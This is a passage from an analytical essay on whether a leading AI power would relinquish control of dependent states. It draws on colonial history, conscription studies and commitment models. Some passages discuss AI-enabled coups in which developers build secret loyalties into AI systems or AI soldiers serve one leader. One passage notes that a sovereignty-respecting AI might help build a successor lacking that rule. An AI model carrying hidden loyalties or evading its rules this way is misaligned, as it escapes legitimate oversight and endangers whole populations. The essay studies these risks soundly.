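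The Suez Canal is a reason to be careful with this last idea. Egypt had something Britain badly needed, and Britain kept troops there until 1956. A data centre on foreign soil makes its owner depend on the host, but it also gives the owner a reason to care who governs there.

Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) describes four strategies. A country can specialise in one part of the supply chain, align with the United States or China, pool resources with others, as the European Union does, or hedge by buying from several suppliers, as Japan does. Its example of alignment is the United Arab Emirates, which used its money, energy and position to get access to advanced American models and large investments in data centres. The country depends on American technology, but Chatham House calls it "a valued partner, not a vassal state". But the paper warns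 that an aligned country has few options if its patron's priorities change, and that none of the four strategies guarantees full sovereignty.

A country can also lose its specialisation without being coerced. In 2014 Google bought the British AI company DeepMind for more than $500 million. At the time, the sale seemed to show confidence in Britain, but Chatham House now counts it as a major strategic loss. If a leader can buy the foreign company it needs, it has no reason to control that company's country.

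All of these bargains depend on the leader still needing something. In a 2026 post, Forethought advises middle powers to exploit the United States' need for their help against China, and to be ready to turn to China if Washington denies them access. This advice depends on the two countries still competing. Forethought also warns that middle powers lose leverage the longer they wait, and considers a future in which the United States produces 99 per cent of the world's output. Little on Leicht's list would interest a state in that position.

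### Why cheap control might last

A leader could keep its dependents because holding them cost almost nothing. Bonfatti and Coşar attribute the conquest of tropical Africa to the low cost of adding a colony for a state that already had a navy. The same reasoning applies to an AI leader, which would build administrative and military systems for its own use. Extending them to a dependent might cost little more than the electricity, in which case a small return would be enough to justify keeping control.

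The most serious challenge to the idea that growth ends empires is that the cost of holding a dependent may also shrink relative to the leader's income. If a dependent's contribution falls from 2 per cent of that income to 0.2 per cent, holding it becomes less worthwhile only if the cost falls proportionally less. In Gartzke and Rohner's model it does, because occupation requires people and their wages rise. If wages did not rise, the cost might fall just as much as the contribution.

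Leaving is also less risky, however, when a state can easily use force. Moscow reversed its withdrawal from Hungary in 1956 partly because it feared losing the country permanently. A state that could return whenever it liked would have less reason to stay, and could leave its dependents alone until one did something it cared about. Whether this counts as relinquishment depends on how often and for what reasons the state would return.

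### Countries not worth ruling

If a dependent offers nothing and still needs some attention, a leader might lose interest in it altogether. Leicht expects many countries to keep getting richer in absolute terms while their exports buy a shrinking share of the world economy. He thinks a country that shuts out American AI to build its own, weaker version would be especially uninteresting to the leader, which already has something better. Raymond Cartier's case for spending the money at home would be much stronger for a leader whose investments there doubled every year.

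Forethought's post suggests that seizing other countries is not an important goal for the United States, since it could grow as rich as it liked and stay safe without doing so. Past imperial powers, by contrast, needed rubber or soldiers from their dependents. But the claim is about a democracy's present aims, and it would be less reassuring if a small group took power in the leading state.

Security could also give a leader reason to keep some control over a country that offered no economic gain. If a poor country could build a dangerous pathogen or its own advanced AI, the leader might insist on a veto over those activities and leave other decisions to the local government. The leader would have no economic reason ever to give up this narrow control.

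Indifference is also poor protection, because a neglected country would be free only as long as nobody wanted its land. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* describes a scenario in which self-sufficient states come to treat their relationships with other countries as expendable, which is a step towards a war that kills everyone.

Forethought therefore proposes that middle powers use their present leverage to make the United States bind itself by building a superintelligence that refuses to crush other states. Optimistically, the United States would give up an option it hardly values and get cooperation in return. But the promise is worth something only if the United States could not retrain or replace the AI later, so it would have to hand over part of its military and political power permanently. Other governments would also struggle to check that it had done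 so. Forethought concedes that Americans might think the idea insane.

### Influence without rule

Selling AI might give the country that leads in it most of what it wants from other countries without the trouble of governing them. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* describes great powers that offer exclusive access to AI in return for natural resources or manufacturing capacity, and attach conditions that shut their rivals out. They would seldom need to cut anyone off, because they could quietly adjust the supply, as large oil producers have done.

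Bonfatti's model supports this prediction, since its industrial leader does not need to annex a colony whose market it already has through open trade. The same would be true for an AI leader as long as other countries bought its products. Leicht notes that governments in Europe and East Asia have begun to favour domestic AI in their purchasing, and he expects barriers against American technology to follow. If many countries closed their markets, this would meet the last of Gartzke and Rohner's conditions. The leader might then use force to open them, though it could also decide they were not worth the effort.

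The leader can also close the market from its own side. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic gave a first group of organisations access to its Mythos model. According to Leicht, the group included no firms or governments outside the United States. When Anthropic wanted to expand the list, the US government intervened. In June an American export-control directive required the company to keep foreign nationals from using two of its models. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* explains that Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the government lifted the controls.

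A supplier with this power may control its customers without ruling them, depending on whether a customer could refuse a demand and live with the consequences. A government that used foreign AI only to draft letters could do without it, but one that relied on it for hospitals, tax collection and air defence might not dare to refuse. Chatham House recommends hedging with models that anyone can download. These would reduce the harm of a cutoff because they keep working after a supplier stops cooperating, but they would fall further behind the newest models every month.

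A leader that gave up formal rule but kept this kind of hold would still have control, as Britain did in Egypt after 1922. This hold could be much harder to escape than Britain's was, because Egypt's government could at least run its own offices without British help.

So far the United States has shown that it can cut off access, but not that it can use the threat to govern another country's policy. Leicht says the June order came out of a dispute between the government and Anthropic over cybersecurity, and no foreign state had to concede anything to end it. The order also cut off American users, which made it expensive to repeat. The United States reversed its 2025 licence requirement for selling one of Nvidia's chips to China, and sellers who want foreign customers will keep pressing for such reversals. A leading power that could cut off one country at a time, at no cost to its own companies,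 would have a far more useful threat.

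## Whether voters, elites and norms would still restrain the holder

A metropole that can threaten a dependent without hurting its own companies also needs very little from its own citizens. France needed conscripts in order to stay in Algeria, and Portugal needed captains willing to serve another tour in Africa, so these men had some power over how long the wars lasted. A state with a decisive AI advantage might not need conscripts or willing captains, and it might be able to pay for its garrisons out of economic growth.

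### What a metropole would still need from its citizens

Machines could eliminate almost all military casualties. In Corneo's model, that would remove the reason growing wealth can end an empire. If machines do all the fighting, the share of the population that dies in a lost war (μ) falls to zero, and any tribute is worth demanding, however rich the state becomes.

But the model includes only deaths in war, and insurgents with no soldiers to shoot at may choose other targets. In August 1958 the FLN attacked oil depots and police in France. Attacks on civilians at home could make citizens want to give up a dependent, but by Mack's reasoning they could also make an optional war feel like self-defence.

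People seem less willing to support a war when their own families might have to fight it. The National Interest's *News Flash* (2011) describes a survey experiment in which conscription reduced public support for war. Politicians appear to respond similarly. The Intercept's *No Kin In the Game* (2017) reports that, during four major American wars, members of Congress without draft-age sons were more likely to support hawkish policies and conscription. But the effect on the public may depend on party. In an experiment about defending South Korea, *Conscription, Inequality, and Partisan Support for War* found that bringing back the draft reduced support among Democrats but not among Republicans.

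It is less clear whether public reluctance restrains governments. Margulies notes in *Drafting restraint* that there is little evidence that states with conscription start fewer conflicts. Warren's model in *Volunteer Militaries, the Draft, and Support for War* suggests a possible reason: a volunteer army leads to more war where a government needs strong public support to fight, while conscription leads to more war where weak support is enough. If machine armies work like volunteer ones, they would loosen the restraint mainly in countries whose governments need strong public support.

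All this concerns starting a war, whereas a metropole has to decide whether to continue an existing commitment. The United States decided to leave Afghanistan in April 2021, more than a year after its last combat death there, so a government can give up a commitment without fresh casualties. But the Taliban had stopped attacking Americans because Washington had promised to go, and President Biden argued that staying would mean more fighting. That argument would be much weaker if the garrison were made up of machines, because renewed fighting would put fewer American lives at risk.

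Taxpayers would also have less reason to object. Scheve and Stasavage (2010) argue in *The Conscription of Wealth* that mass mobilisation for war led to demands for higher taxes on the wealthy, so that the sacrifice would be shared more fairly. An elite that held a dependent without mobilising anyone would escape those demands. Growth would shrink the remaining cost relative to the economy, as it did for the fast-growing metropole in the overstretch example.

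If machines replaced soldiers, citizens could still object on grounds of conscience, but they would know less about what was being done. Part of what the French public knew about torture in Algeria came from conscripts who had served there. Machines would keep records, but the government would own those records. *Do Soldiers Get a Say?*, by Krebs, Ralston and colleagues, cites research finding that public support for a military operation in the United States depends partly on whether people believe the soldiers want to be there. Without soldiers, citizens would lose that guide. And if AI made control less bloody, critics would have to object to domination itself, which probably upsets fewer people than torture does.

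Parliaments would keep their formal powers over war, but lawmakers wrote many of these with soldiers in mind. An American president who uses force without congressional approval must report it within 48 hours and end hostilities within 60 days. In 2011 the government argued that its air strikes in Libya did not count as hostilities. Patell and Guest point out that a 2014 bill to reform the system would have covered only combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, or that the president expected to last that long. An attack with AI weapons might meet neither condition. Legislators could rewrite the rules, but a government that no longer had to ask them for troops would be under less pressure to obey.

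Replacing troops with robots would also weaken the groups that have blocked withdrawals. A robot garrison would have few officers worried about their careers and would not need settlers. The company that supplied the robots might lobby to keep its contract, but it would be unlikely to seize government offices, as settlers did in Algiers in 1958.

### The mass army and the vote

Some scholars argue that ordinary people gained political influence because rulers needed them to fight. If so, they could lose that influence when rulers no longer need them.

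Mass armies depended on particular technologies. Before railways, an army had to feed itself largely from the land it crossed. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2012), Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage compared thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. Armies became much larger after 1859, when railways first played a major part in a war, and smaller after about 1970, when precision weapons made huge armies less useful. The evidence is stronger for railways than for precision weapons. The French Revolution made little difference to army size across the great powers, contrary to a common view.

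Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues (2018), in *The Martial Origins of Democracy*, tested whether conscription and war were linked to extensions of the vote. In countries where some men still could not vote, they found 47 extensions to poorer men in 1,371 yearly observations. The estimated chance of an extension in a given year was 11.9 per cent for countries with conscription that were at war, 2.3 per cent for those with conscription in peacetime, and about 1.5 per cent for those without conscription, in war or peace. Conscription did not raise the chance of votes for women, which supports the idea that governments were compensating the men they sent to fight.

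People in dependents sometimes made the same bargain. In 1915 and 1916 Blaise Diagne, who represented Senegal's oldest colonial towns in the French parliament, secured citizenship for their inhabitants in return for military service. In August 1917, while Indian soldiers were fighting for Britain in the Middle East, the British government promised India gradual progress towards responsible government. A metropole with machine soldiers would not have to make such concessions in return for military service.

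The broader claim that democracy depends on mass armies is open to good objections. Ingesson and colleagues found no effect of conscription on transitions to democracy as a whole, and conscription did not protect democracies from coups. Britain extended the vote in 1867 and 1884 without conscripting anyone. The United States ended its draft in 1973, and France and Germany later suspended theirs, but citizens of all three countries kept the vote.

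That last objection is the strongest, but it only covers governments that stopped needing conscripts. Those governments still needed people as workers, taxpayers, police and volunteers. AI could replace people in most of these roles at about the same time, which no democracy has yet experienced.

### Who would make the decision

Voters might not get to decide what happens to dependents. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that a small group could use AI to seize power because it would no longer need thousands of people to cooperate. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to him personally. Developers could build secret loyalties into systems the state relied on, or a few people could keep the most powerful systems for themselves. In 1961 French conscripts refused to follow the generals who had seized Algiers, but AI soldiers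 would refuse only if someone had designed them to.

A small ruling group that voters and other elites could not restrain would face little domestic pressure to leave its dependents, but also few obstacles if it wanted to. De Gaulle used the strong presidency he had created to get out of Algeria. The future of a dependent territory would rest with a few people, and its freedom would be insecure even after a withdrawal. If the metropole could return at will, and each new ruler had a 10 per cent chance of wanting the territory back, the territory would have about a 35 per cent chance of still being free after ten changes of ruler.

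Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers the possibility that the first project to build AGI becomes, in effect, a world government. It favours having several democracies run the project together, which would bring back veto points because the others could oppose a member that became authoritarian. The arrangement would also be temporary, with a binding agreement to renegotiate it after some years, as the members of the satellite organisation Intelsat once did.

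Most of the countries likely to become dependents would have no vote. Forethought defends this partly with a survey of 24 countries in which 64 per cent of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join the project. European governments also used to decide which peoples were ready for power, and they judged that very few were. Instead of votes, Forethought would offer outsiders large benefits and credible reassurances that nobody would violate their sovereignty.

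### Norms when nobody can punish

Reassurances protect outsiders only if the holder would have some reason to regret breaking them. Norms have provided such reasons in several ways, some of which do not depend on other states being able to punish the holder.

Refusing to recognise a state's rule is the restraint that depends most on the power of other states. It hurt Portugal because other governments could then openly arm the guerrillas fighting Portuguese rule. The holder of a decisive AI advantage would not need other states to recognise its rule, and governments that relied on its AI might be afraid to refuse recognition. The UN General Assembly could pass another resolution like 1514, but it would have no means of enforcing it.

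Reputation matters mainly to states that will need others' trust again. Patell and Guest argue that a state with a decisive advantage might outgrow the international system and stop caring how others treat it. They think such a state would still have some reason to keep its promises, because it might prefer being admired for its prosperity to ruling as a tyrant, but that this reason is probably too weak to make a promise credible by itself. They also doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary if the United States seemed to gain from it.

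Shame can restrain a government even when its critics have little power. The prisoners who died at Hola had no means of punishing the British government, but members of its own party could embarrass it in parliament. Critics could still embarrass the government of a country with a decisive AI advantage, as long as they could find out what it was doing and speak freely. But a small group that had seized power could exclude its critics.

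A leader's own beliefs can be a restraint even without pressure from an audience. The United States gave up the Panama Canal although Panama could not have taken it by force. President Jimmy Carter thought the 1903 treaty that gave Washington control was unjust, though American officials also feared sabotage and hostility across Latin America. Carter signed treaties in 1977 that transferred the canal to Panama at the end of 1999. The Senate approved each treaty with one vote to spare.

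In January 2025 President Trump said that the United States was taking back the Panama Canal, and he would not rule out force. Panama refused, but within weeks it announced that it would leave the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas investment programme. Carter's belief had helped lead the United States to give up the canal, but it did not bind later presidents.

### Promises made before the lead is won

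Patell and Guest ask how the United States could bind itself before it had a decisive AI advantage. They worry that rival states might start a preventive war if they expected American AI to threaten their survival. They propose a strategy of restraint, in which the United States would show in advance that it would not use its advantage to threaten its rivals' survival.

One approach uses costly signals, which either reveal a state's intentions or change what it will later want to do. A state ties its hands when it arranges to face a penalty only if it breaks its promise, for example by making the promise publicly. It bears a sunk cost immediately and an instalment cost later, whether or not it keeps its promise. It bears a reducible cost immediately but recovers it if it keeps its promise.

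In the basic model, a leader makes a promise and faces a penalty, m, for breaking it. Its rival then either attacks, which costs each side c, or waits, which lets the leader gain an advantage. An aggressive leader that exploits this advantage gains V_D minus m, and the rival loses V_B. The aggressive leader therefore keeps its promise only if m is at least as large as V_D. A sunk cost doesn't help, because the leader pays it whether or not it keeps the promise. The promise also reveals little about the leader's intentions, because an aggressive leader also wants to avoid a war and would make the same promise as a peaceful one.

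Patell and Guest identify two problems with such promises. The first is a power shift, in which future gains come to exceed today's penalties. A penalty of 20 restrains a leader that would gain 10 by breaking its promise, but not one that would gain 200 once AI had made dominance far more valuable. The second is a type shift, in which a peaceful state becomes aggressive because new leaders take over or because power changes the existing ones. If the chance of this is p, the rival does better to wait only if p is no greater than c/V_B, where c is what it would lose in a war and V_B is what it would lose by being dominated. If those losses are 10 and 100, it should wait only if it thinks the chance is 10 per cent or less. The Panama Canal shows that a country's aims can change even without a new technological advantage.

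Patell and Guest's other approach is a foreclosure guarantee, an action that makes it impossible, or very difficult, for the leader to abuse its advantage. Forethought's superintelligence that refuses to crush other states would be one such guarantee. Developers could start by writing respect for sovereignty into the documents that specify how their AI systems should behave, but they cannot yet make AI refuse requests reliably. Other governments would also have to verify that there were no secret systems. An AI that followed the rule might still help to build a successor that did not, or invent something useful for conquest while doing ordinary research. A badly written rule would also be dangerous if nobody could remove it.

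A more speculative proposal is to have an independent party hold valuable assets in escrow. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely. If it broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy them. The value of these assets would have to grow with the American economy to remain a deterrent, and the United States might be strong enough to take the chips back.

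In Patell and Guest's model, the leader makes a promise to its rivals only because it fears a preventive war, which a small dependent cannot threaten. But the leader might also gain much less from breaking its word to a dependent. If it could buy a poor country's ore and rent its ports, ruling the country might be worth so little that even a modest penalty would deter it.

The type shift is worse for dependents than for rivals. A rival may need reassurance only until it catches up, but a country with no prospect of catching up needs every later leader to keep the promise. Some of the proposed mechanisms would not help dependents. Weapons that could fire only in response to an attack might prevent a new conquest, but they would not end existing control. A dependent could not hold the chips in escrow, because the metropole could order it to give them back.

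### The hopeful case

Leaders have sometimes given up control of dependents when they had the means to keep it, as Carter did in Panama and Gorbachev did in Eastern Europe in 1989, when he chose not to use force. Great wealth would make this easier, because the leader would hardly miss what a dependent contributed.

Amadori and colleagues quote a proposal of this kind from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. Once the United States was clearly going to win the AI race, it would offer China and other adversaries a deal. It would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and promise not to interfere in their affairs, and they would accept rules against the spread of dangerous AI.

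Wealth does not reliably make countries generous. Rich countries gave just over half of one per cent of their national income in official aid in 1961 and about a third of one per cent in 2024, although they had become much richer. Giving up a dependent might be easier than giving money, since the leading power would lose something it hardly used. But keeping the dependent might also cost almost nothing, so a little pride or fear could be enough to prevent withdrawal.

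Commitments are probably easiest to get before anyone has gained a decisive advantage. Patell and Guest think limited measures could work while other governments are still unsure whether such an advantage is possible, whether the United States would get it and whether it would abuse it. Small countries could benefit from promises that Washington made mainly to reassure stronger ones. If American AI systems followed the United Nations Charter's rules on sovereignty, those rules would protect Ghana as well as China.

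A deal between the leading powers might not protect small countries. Aschenbrenner proposes promising non-interference to America's adversaries, but two great powers that agreed to leave each other alone could still divide the remaining countries between them.
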